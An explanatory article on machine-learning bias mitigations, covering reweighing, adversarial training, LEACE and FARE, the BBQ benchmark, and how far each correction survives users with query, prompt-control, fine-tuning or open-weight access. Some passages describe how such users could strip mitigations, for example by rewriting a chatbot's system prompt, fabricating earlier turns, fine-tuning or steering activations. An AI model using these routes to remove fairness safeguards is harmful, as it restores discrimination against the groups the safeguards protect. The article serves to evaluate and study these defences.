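# How well bias mitigations in machine learning withstand users with access to the model

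## What bias mitigations change, and what access to a model allows

A bias mitigation in machine learning is a change that developers make to a model's training data, training procedure or outputs to reduce unfair differences in how the model treats social groups. The models range from classifiers that sort loan or job applications to chatbots that answer questions about people. The field is fairly young. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on classifiers for tabular data and found fewer than ten from any year before 2017.

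Developers usually measure a mitigation's effect on the model as they run it themselves. Some users send the model questions over the internet, some pay the developer to retrain it on their own examples, and some download it. Whether the mitigation still works for these users depends on where in the system the developer applied it and how much of the system they can access.

### How a model comes to treat groups differently

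A classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each training example pairs a description of a case with a label such as "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels as often as possible, without distinguishing good reasons for a label from bad ones.

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three ways in which data can go wrong. First, the data may record past discrimination. An employment bureau's records may show that companies favoured Caucasian men for board positions, and a model fitted to those records will reproduce that preference. Second, different people may have recorded different parts of the data. If the interviewer who covers one region's hospitals diagnoses anxiety more readily than colleagues elsewhere, that region's patients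 will appear more anxious. Third, the data may lack a relevant fact that correlates with a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or religion on which decisions should not unfairly depend. For example, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage after a job loss. If ethnicity correlates with such help, a model that uses ethnicity as a stand-in will predict default better, but refusing loans on that ground is still illegal.

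Deleting the protected attribute may not remove bias, because other columns often carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these redundant encodings. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, once with the sex column and once without. The tree put men in the high-income class more often than women by 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, the deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

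In their basic training, language models learn to predict words in running text instead of learning from labelled cases. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) traces their stereotypes and derogatory language to the mass of uncurated internet text on which developers typically train them. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) report an example in *BIASFREEBENCH*, a comparison of mitigation methods. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, a short text about two people who share an office. One jogs after work, and the other uses a wheelchair. When asked which of them is productive, the model chose the jogger.

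### Two measures that can conflict

Take 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty of the first and thirty of the second have a positive label, say "repaid the loan". Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the model's decision (1 is the favourable one) and G for the group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share who receive the favourable decision:

$$\text{gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

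Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. Equalised odds is a different requirement, which compares like with like:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For y = 1 this equalises the true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. For y = 0 it equalises the false positive rates, so people who would default also have the same chance of a loan in either group.

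Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalised odds, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Among the applicants above, a perfect predictor approves 60 people from A and 30 from B, which satisfies equalised odds but leaves a parity gap of 0.30. If both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the gap is (t − f) × (0.60 − 0.30), where 0.60 and 0.30 are the groups' repayment rates. The gap is zero only when t = f, which means the decision carries no information about who repays.

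Equalised odds also has a weakness, because it assumes the labels are correct. If Y records a prejudiced manager's past hiring decisions, a model can satisfy the formula while reproducing the prejudice. The choice of measure therefore depends on how much one trusts the labels, and a claim that someone has undone a mitigation means little unless it specifies the measure used.

### Three places to intervene

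Surveys sort bias mitigation methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing; some use more than one. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a developer needs the training data but not necessarily the model for pre-processing, the model during training for in-processing, and only the outputs for most post-processing.

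Reweighing is a simple pre-processing method, and it shows how loosely a correction can attach to a model. Its idea is to count some examples more heavily than others, so that group and label become statistically independent. Kamiran and Calders give each example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group},\ \text{label})}$$

which is the frequency that its combination of group and label would have under independence, divided by the frequency it actually has. (These sample weights belong to the examples, and are not the weights inside the model.) Among the 200 applicants above, each group makes up half and 90 people, or 45%, have positive labels. Suppose now that the labels record biased past decisions.

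| Group and label | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Sample weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 60 | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, negative | 40 | 0.275 | 0.200 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, positive | 30 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 1.50 | 45 |
| B, negative | 70 | 0.275 | 0.350 | 0.786 | 55 |

Each group now has 45 weighted positives out of a weighted total of 100, so the gap in the training data is zero. During training, a mistake on one of B's positives counts twice as much as a mistake on one of A's.

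The method leaves every label and feature unchanged. Anyone who trains on the same table of applicants without the sample weights is therefore using data with 60 positives in one group and 30 in the other, and a model that reproduces those rates has the original gap of 0.30. This requires no skill or knowledge of how the mitigation worked. Real models do not reproduce the rates in their labels exactly (in the US census data, the labels had a gap of 19.45 points and the decision tree had a gap of 16.48), but the bias returns for the same reason.

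Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the data itself. In one version, duplicating some borderline cases and deleting others reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Someone who receives only the altered data cannot simply leave the correction out, but someone with the original records can.

In-processing changes the loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss ordinarily measures prediction errors, but a developer can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient that sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A stricter variant imposes a constraint, which is a limit on the model's bias during training.

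The best-known alternative to a fixed penalty uses a second model, the adversary. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a predictor of income together with an adversary whose task was to work out a person's sex from the predictor's output. Where the adversary succeeds, the output carries information about sex. Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little; training repeatedly moves every weight a small step the other way. Zhang and colleagues replaced the predictor's usual gradient with

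$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

where W stands for the predictor's weights, L_P for its loss and L_A for the adversary's. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes whatever part of that improvement would also help the adversary, and the third pushes the weights in a direction that makes the adversary do worse, with a strength set by α. To aim for equalised odds, they gave the adversary the true label as well, so that it could profit only from information about sex beyond what the label already contains.

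On the Adult data, a standard set of US census records, the ordinary model wrongly classified 2.5% of low-earning women and 9.2% of low-earning men as high earners. With the adversary, the figures were 6.5% and 7.0%. The share of high earners that the model missed went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Both error rates became nearly equal for women and men, but the gap in missed high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men.

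Adversarial training has a reputation for being unpredictable, and its inventors called it "hard to get right". Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark built on 45,079 training runs, found that raising the coefficient of most in-processing methods reliably shrank the gap, whereas adversarial training gave scattered results that were hard to control. The penalty and the adversary exist only during training. The developer delivers a set of weights that give fairer outputs, and if someone later retrains the model on the ordinary loss, nothing in that training keeps the outputs fairer.

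Post-processing does not change the model. Hardt and colleagues start from a score, such as a credit score, and choose a separate cut-off for each group, with some randomisation where necessary, so that error rates match across groups. The rule needs only the score and the person's group, so it is easy to add to an existing system. However, anyone who can read the model's output before the rule is applied still gets the uncorrected score.

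### The same families in language models

Chatbots have no single favourable decision to equalise, but developers intervene at much the same points. They can curate the training data, the counterpart of pre-processing, by swapping identity terms so that "he" and "she" occur in the same contexts, or by writing example answers that contradict a stereotype. For example, Xu and colleagues trained chat models to follow a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work with one describing a young woman.

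Preference training corresponds roughly to in-processing. The developer supplies pairs of answers to the same input, with one marked as preferred, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Safe RLHF first trains two auxiliary models to score answers for helpfulness and harm, then uses both scores to train the chatbot.

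Other mitigations act while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among them. This is called decoding. Software can lower the probability of abusive continuations at each step, or alter the model's internal calculation before it arrives at the probabilities. Gallegos and colleagues call such methods intra-processing and keep "post-processing" for changes to the finished text. Developers may also add an instruction to the conversation, asking the model to avoid a certain kind of bias or to reason step by step before it answers.

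Xu and colleagues compared four prompting methods with four training methods on questions where the text does not settle the answer, measuring the share of responses that did not follow the stereotype. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% with no mitigation. Supervised training on anti-stereotypical answers left the score at 52.1%, DPO raised it to 58.6%, and Safe RLHF lowered it to 46.1%. Prompting the model to rewrite the question without its biased content and then answer the rewritten version raised the score to 95.5%. For all six models that received both kinds of method, prompting scored higher on average than training.

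The measure gives full credit for picking the person whom the stereotype does not target, even though the text supports neither choice, so a model that always named one of the two people at random would score about 50%. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the extra prompt gets the 52.4% again, just as anyone who trains without the sample weights gets the gap of 0.30 again. One training method also did well. It deliberately trains a biased copy of the model, computes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original. This brought Llama to 82.8% and, unlike prompting, it changes the weights.

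### What each kind of access permits

Query access, which auditors call black-box access, lets a person send inputs to a hosted model and read its outputs. It is the weakest kind of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks kinds of access by how close they bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, and argues that any audit needs at least query access. With it, a person can send a classifier pairs of applications that differ only in a name and compare the decisions, or estimate the parity gap from a few thousand queries. With a chatbot, a person can keep rewording a prompt until the model gives a biased answer. But the developer's filters, standing instructions and cut-offs stay in place, and the company can log the queries and block the account.

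A user who controls the conversation record can do more. A chatbot's underlying model keeps no record of earlier messages between requests, so the surrounding software sends it the conversation so far each time, normally starting with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). On an ordinary chat page, the user writes only the newest message. Many programming interfaces let the caller write the whole record, including different instructions or made-up earlier exchanges in which the model seems to have gone along with a stereotype. Some services also let the caller supply the opening words of the next answer. None of this changes the model's weights, but replacing the system prompt may remove a mitigation that consisted of an instruction.

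A hosted fine-tuning service lets the user change the weights without seeing them. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. The user uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the user gets query access to the altered model. This training can alter a bias correction stored in the weights. The company can still screen the uploaded examples, test the altered model before releasing it, and shut it down.

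Those controls no longer apply once a user has downloaded the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its holder has white-box access, which means they can read the weights, gradients and activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes from a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change with every word. Someone who records activations for many inputs can look for patterns that correspond to a person's sex or to an impending refusal. They can also alter the model's behaviour without retraining it by changing the activations while it runs, for example by adding the same list of numbers at one stage of the calculation every time. This is called activation steering.

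Gradients show which way to move the weights, but they can also show which changes to the input would make a chosen answer more likely. This replaces much of the trial and error of querying. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for giving auditors white-box access because it allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation of the model, and fine-tuning. Someone who wants to restore the bias can use the same techniques, which is one reason people disagree about releasing weights openly.

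Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The user can share B and A as a separate file, add their product permanently to W, or remove them to restore the original model.

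Where a correction sits largely settles which of these kinds of access can reach it.

| Mitigation | Where the correction sits | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | In the sample weights, and through them in the trained model | Retraining on the same data without them; fine-tuning |
| Fairness penalty or adversary | In the model's weights | Fine-tuning, hosted or local |
| Group thresholds | In a rule applied to the score | Any access to the score itself |
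| Curated data, preference training | In the model's weights | Fine-tuning; possibly prompts or activation steering |
| Instructions in a prompt | In the conversation record | Control of that record |
| Steering at decoding time | In the software that runs the model | Running the weights in other software |

A change to a model that can affect a bias mitigation will not necessarily remove it. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot on recipes might or might not change how it treats social groups, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

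### Scoring stereotypes and abuse in text

The most common test of stereotyping in chat models is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 templates by hand, each based on a documented stereotype, and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions about age, disability, religion, race and other characteristics. Each item has an ambiguous version, which mentions two people but gives no reason to choose between them, and a disambiguated version, which adds the missing facts. In the ambiguous version of one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class, and a model asked who is bad at math should answer that it cannot tell. In the disambiguated version, the boy finds the class too easy and the girl fears failing it, so the correct answer is the girl. In other items, the added facts contradict the stereotype. Every item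 also comes with the opposite question, such as who is good at math, to catch models that tend to choose one label whatever the question.

Accuracy is the first score. The second, the bias score, looks only at answers that name a person. In disambiguated contexts it is

$$s_{\text{DIS}} = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

and it runs from −1, where every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every one follows it. For ambiguous contexts Parrish and colleagues compute the same ratio and multiply it by the error rate, 1 − accuracy, because a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions, correctly declines to choose in 60, follows the stereotype in 30 and goes against it in 10. The ratio gives 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, the error rate is 0.4, and the bias score is 0.20.

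The original study tested models that are small by present standards. More than half of each model's errors on ambiguous questions were stereotyped answers, and the share was about 77% for the most capable model. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy was still up to 3.4 percentage points higher if the answer agreed with the stereotype.

The bias score and accuracy mean little unless they are reported together, with accuracy given for both ambiguous and disambiguated contexts. A model that always picks a person at random has a bias score near zero but never answers an ambiguous question correctly. *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for catching compliance risks during the training of language models, uses a version of the formula that sets the ratio to zero when no answer names a person. Taken literally, this version scores a model that always answers "unknown" in disambiguated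 contexts as completely anti-stereotypical. Parrish and colleagues themselves warn that a low score does not prove a model unbiased, since each category rests on a few dozen templates and all of them reflect stereotypes current in the United States. Other researchers have built versions of the benchmark for other societies, and *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) presents one for the Philippines.

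Toxicity is simpler to define but harder to measure precisely. A tester gives the model a fixed set of prompts and passes each response to a separate classifier, which estimates whether the text is hateful or abusive. The toxicity rate is the share of responses that the classifier flags, so 12 flagged responses out of 1,000 give a rate of 1.2%. The rate depends on the prompts, the number of responses drawn for each, and the score above which the classifier counts a text as toxic, so two rates are comparable only if all three match. The classifier also makes mistakes. In one test, Xu and colleagues took a majority vote of three automatic judges, one of them a toxicity detector, and found that the vote agreed with human readers 94% of the time. That agreement is good, but the remaining errors could hide a difference of a percentage point or two between models. Classifiers may also make more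 mistakes on some dialects than on others. Parrish and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate speech detectors performed differently on tweets in African American English and in Standard American English.

### When a mitigation counts as defeated

It seems reasonable to call a mitigation defeated when a user with a given kind of access brings the measured bias of the model's outputs back to about its original level, or higher, and the model still does its job. Checking this requires measuring bias on the same scale in the original model, the mitigated model and the model the user ends up with. If a mitigation cuts a parity gap from 0.30 to 0.05 and a user's retraining raises it to 0.20, the user has undone three fifths of the improvement. The model must still do its job because clumsy fine-tuning may worsen a chatbot's bias score just by making it produce gibberish, and nobody would use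 that chatbot.

Weaker results are still useful, but they need different names. One is recovering information the developer tried to remove. If an analyst can infer an applicant's sex from a model's activations, the removal has failed, but the model's decisions may still be even-handed. Parrish and colleagues likewise point out that bias in a language model's internal representations does not by itself show that its outputs will be biased. Another weaker result is getting a single biased answer after a thousand attempts, which shows that the model can produce such an answer but is very little evidence of what an ordinary user will see.

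The definition leaves out intent because the same change to a model can be an attack or an oversight. An attacker wants the biased behaviour, or wants to show that it can be obtained, and will try another method if the first fails. Someone who removes the correction by accident would have preferred to keep it. Reweighing is again the clearest example of accidental loss. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for bias mitigation, implements it as a function that returns the sample weights separately, and its documentation warns that this departs from the conventions of scikit-learn, the programming library it is designed to work with. An engineer who saves the table of applicants but not the weights, and later retrains the model on that table, restores the full gap without knowing that the model had ever been corrected. A fairness test after retraining would alert the engineer to the problem, but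 it would only show an attacker that the attack had worked.

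## Removing group information from data, and recovering it

Some data owners want other companies to make predictions from their records without being able to use a protected attribute. Deleting the attribute's column or reweighing the records leaves information about the attribute in the other columns. An owner can instead share only the output of an encoder, a function that turns each record or text into a list of numbers called a representation (or embedding). The encoder should keep the information that is useful for prediction and remove information about the protected attribute.

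To recover group information, a recipient who knows the group of some of the people, such as their own customers, can train a classifier to predict group from representation and then apply it to everyone else. They do not need the encoder or the original records.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) planned for two kinds of vendor that might receive a learned representation of the data. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial vendor is trying to discriminate. The paper's method trains the encoder alongside a model standing in for each vendor. A task predictor uses the representation to predict the label, as the indifferent vendor would, and an adversary uses it to predict the group.

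Training alternates between two steps. First, the encoder and the task predictor update their weights to reduce both the prediction error and the adversary's success, while the adversary stays fixed. Then the adversary updates its weights to predict the group better, while the other two stay fixed. After training, the owner keeps only the encoder. If the owner does not yet know what recipients will want to predict, they can add a fourth network, trained to rebuild the original record from the representation and the group. This stops the encoder from discarding everything irrelevant to one task.

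The adversary of Zhang and colleagues saw only the predictor's output. Here it sees the whole representation, and this is what allows a statement about classifiers that nobody has trained yet. For demographic parity, the adversary h tries to maximise

$$s(h) = P(h=A \mid G=A) + P(h=B \mid G=B) - 1$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Now take any classifier trained on the representations, say one that approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. An adversary could copy it and guess "A" for everyone it approves. That adversary would be right about 60% of A and 70% of B, so its score would be 0.30, exactly the classifier's parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high. Its score is therefore a ceiling on the parity gap of every classifier that anyone could train on these representations.

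This depends on the adversary being the best possible one. The adversary in an actual training run is one network of a fixed size, and it may score far below what a better one could reach.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on insurance records of over 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the protected attribute. They trained ordinary classifiers on the representations to predict ten medical conditions and added up the differences between age groups in false positive and false negative rates. Of the five approaches they compared, theirs had the smallest total for seven conditions. Compared with a model trained directly on the records, it reduced the total from 0.419 to 0.199 for one condition, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 for another. A separate network could still predict the age group from the representations with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% from representations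 made without any fairness measure and about 74% from always guessing the larger group. So the encoder had removed over half of the usable information about age. None of the ten condition classifiers was trained to discriminate, so they all represented indifferent vendors.

### A fresh classifier on text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied that leftover information in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets at a time. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from a statistical model that used location and wording, so they reflect dialect as much as race. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right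 half the time.

During training, the adversary's accuracy on the task with emojis and race fell to around 50% and stayed there, as a developer would hope. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had not been trained on.

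| Encoder's task | Attribute | Recovered without adversarial training | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, then, the adversary had achieved very little, although its own accuracy suggested complete success.

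A recipient who wanted to discriminate could turn the classifier's 56% accuracy into a parity gap by approving only the people it assigns to one group. With groups of equal size, the gap would be 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, compared with 0.29 if the encoder had been trained without an adversary. The mitigation reduces the gap this recipient can create, but by much less than its owner would expect from the adversary's 49.0% accuracy.

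The adversary may have missed attributes that an identical network later recovered because the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, whereas the later classifier trained on a fixed encoder. Overfitting, which would have removed the attributes from the training tweets only, is a less likely explanation, because new classifiers also recovered them from those tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. Rare words seem to have contributed as well. The tweets that nearly all of ten such classifiers got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they split evenly, and an encoder has few chances during training to adjust to a rare word.

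Stronger adversaries gave mixed results. In the emoji task, training against five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8% but lowered emoji accuracy by 3.6 points. With ten, the encoder could not learn its task. The practical lesson, which has held up well, is that an owner should test a finished encoder with newly trained classifiers, because the adversary's own score does not show whether the group information has been removed.

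### Debiased word embeddings

Researchers working on word embeddings had run into a similar problem without any adversary. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Language software of the 2010s relied heavily on these embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and removed that component from every word that is not gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings to concentrate gender information in a single number, which the user could then drop. Both methods worked, according to the measure of bias that both groups used.

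Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a word's original gender bias could be recovered from its debiased embedding. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest bias before debiasing, half male-biased and half female-biased, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which way each word had been biased. On the other 4,000, the classifier was right 88.88% of the time with the debiased embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. With those of Zhao and colleagues, it was right 96.53% of the time, compared with 98.65% for ordinary embeddings. An algorithm that used no labels sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, which matched the gender split with 92.5% accuracy for the Bolukbasi embeddings and 85.6% for the Zhao embeddings.

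Words stay grouped as before because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between them. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

These figures are for the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so they overstate how well the method would do on an average word. Gonen and Goldberg also did not train a hiring or lending model on the embeddings. They argued that a résumé classifier could learn a preference from some gendered words and apply it to others. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that the embeddings still contain gender information a classifier could use.

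### Linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes more than one direction. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction that the classifier uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. INLP can remove many dimensions and still leave some of the information behind. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase part-of-speech information from the representations of BERT, an early language model. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

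Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions and needed no rounds. For two groups it removes a single direction. It replaces each representation x by

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. P picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages then differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the two averages identical. Among all linear edits with this effect, LEACE changes the data least, as measured by mean squared distance.

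Belrose and colleagues proved that if the groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor of group membership can achieve a lower expected loss than the best predictor that gives everyone the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including those normally used to fit linear and logistic regressions. If the averages differ, some linear predictor does better on at least the loss used in logistic regression. The first result follows because a linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average representation, and with a convex loss, spreading scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. When the groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, so giving everyone that score does at least as well as the original predictor.

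This guarantee does not ensure that a classifier has equal true positive rates for women and men. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how far these rates differed when a classifier predicted people's professions. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, as any recipient of such data would normally do, the difference rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the guarantee, because LEACE makes the average score of all women equal to that of all men, but does not equalise the scores of women and men who are in fact surgeons, for example.

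### Two features whose product is the group

A small example shows what linear erasure can leave behind. Each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A person's group is the product x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Group (x₁ × x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each feature averages 0 in both group +1 and group −1, so LEACE has no difference in averages to remove and returns the data unchanged. A logistic regression fitted to predict the group gives everybody a probability of one half. Anyone who multiplies the two features can still identify every person's group.

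A linear classifier can still beat chance here, so the theorem is slightly misstated when people summarise it, as they sometimes do, as saying that none can. The rule "approve if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" adds up the features and applies a cut-off, and it approves only people with two positive features. If approval counts as a guess of group +1, the guess is right in three of the four rows. The rule approves half of group +1 and nobody in group −1, a parity gap of 0.50. A lender might adopt such a rule without any thought of the group. The theorem concerns the average loss of a fitted model, which implies little about what happens once somebody applies a cut-off to the score.

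Erased information can also be recovered from real data. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the permitted task and the other was treated as sensitive. They measured recovery of the sensitive attribute by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data used for the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. Small neural networks, which can combine features much as multiplication does, averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

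### Erasure when the group and the outcome are linked

He and colleagues also proved that linear erasure has a drawback whenever the group is statistically related to what the recipient is supposed to predict. In the previous section's loan example, 60% of A and 30% of B repay. If a linear score averages 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default, whichever group they belong to, it averages 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B. LEACE forces those two group averages to be equal. After erasure, any linear score that still separates repayers from defaulters must therefore treat A and B differently among people with the same outcome. The same conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds was already known for decisions.

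In their main example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, but wants to conceal whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the representations predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone would give 0.886, so an auditor who used that as the benchmark would conclude that the representations leak nothing extra. But among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers still reached 0.771.

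He and colleagues propose making the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. LEACE had lowered linear detection of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The new version brought it back up to 0.865, and attackers did about as well as before, at 0.767. For the faces, the new version helped only where the two attributes were strongly related, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant. SPLINCE, a recent eraser from Holstege and colleagues that preserves the linear relation to the task, behaved almost exactly like LEACE once recipients refitted their linear models.

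An older defence made the tube easier to predict for neural networks that knew the diagnosis, by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the untouched data. The defence calculates the average difference between the representations of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts it according to each patient's own status. Most of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction pushes apart the representations of two patients with the same diagnosis if only one has a tube.

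### A ceiling for every classifier

Even if one classifier, or one family of classifiers, fails to predict people's group, another classifier trained later might succeed. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by limiting what the encoder can output. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. No classifier can tell apart two people in the same cell, so the owner can work out the worst case by counting how many people from each group are in each cell.

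Suppose 100 people from A and 100 from B fall into three cells, with 50 from A and 40 from B in the first, 30 from each in the second, and 20 from A and 30 from B in the third. To favour A as much as possible, a classifier approves the first cell and rejects the third; its decision on the second doesn't affect the gap in approval rates. The gap is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and no other classifier, however complicated, can produce a larger one. In the product example, the four combinations would form four cells with one group each, so the owner would see immediately from the counts that the largest possible gap is 1. Merging cells that differ only in x₂ would reduce it to 0, but x₂ would be lost.

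Counts from a sample are estimates, so Jovanović and colleagues add a margin for error. They compute confidence intervals for the size of each group and for its share of every cell, then bound the error in adding up the cells, keeping the total chance of a mistake to 5%. In one example, on medical records with age as the protected attribute, a classifier had a parity gap of 26.2% and the certified upper bound was 39.1%. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below that bound.

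The certificate holds only if the encoder has finitely many outputs, the people in the owner's sample come from the same population as those the recipient will judge, and the recipient sees nothing except the encoder's output. It therefore does not cover a recipient who can match the representations to names or postcodes. The ceiling can also be too high to be reassuring. When Jovanović and colleagues reused the medical representations for new prediction tasks, some classifiers with measured gaps of at most 0.05 had ceilings of 0.43 or 0.57. Accuracy fell only modestly, with the best classifiers on the certified representations coming within 1.5% of those on the raw data. For an owner who must hand data to someone untrustworthy, this is the strongest of the methods here, because the guarantee does not depend on guessing what the recipient will try.

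### When the recipient sees only predictions

An owner can also keep the representations and release only a model's predictions. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, worked out how much these reveal about a protected attribute with two values. For yes-or-no decisions, the best achievable accuracy in guessing the group, averaged over the two groups, is

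$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{parity gap})$$

The best attack reaches 65% with a gap of 0.30 and 50%, the same as a coin toss, with no gap. If the model releases scores instead of decisions, the best attack is limited to 50% exactly when the scores are statistically independent of the group.

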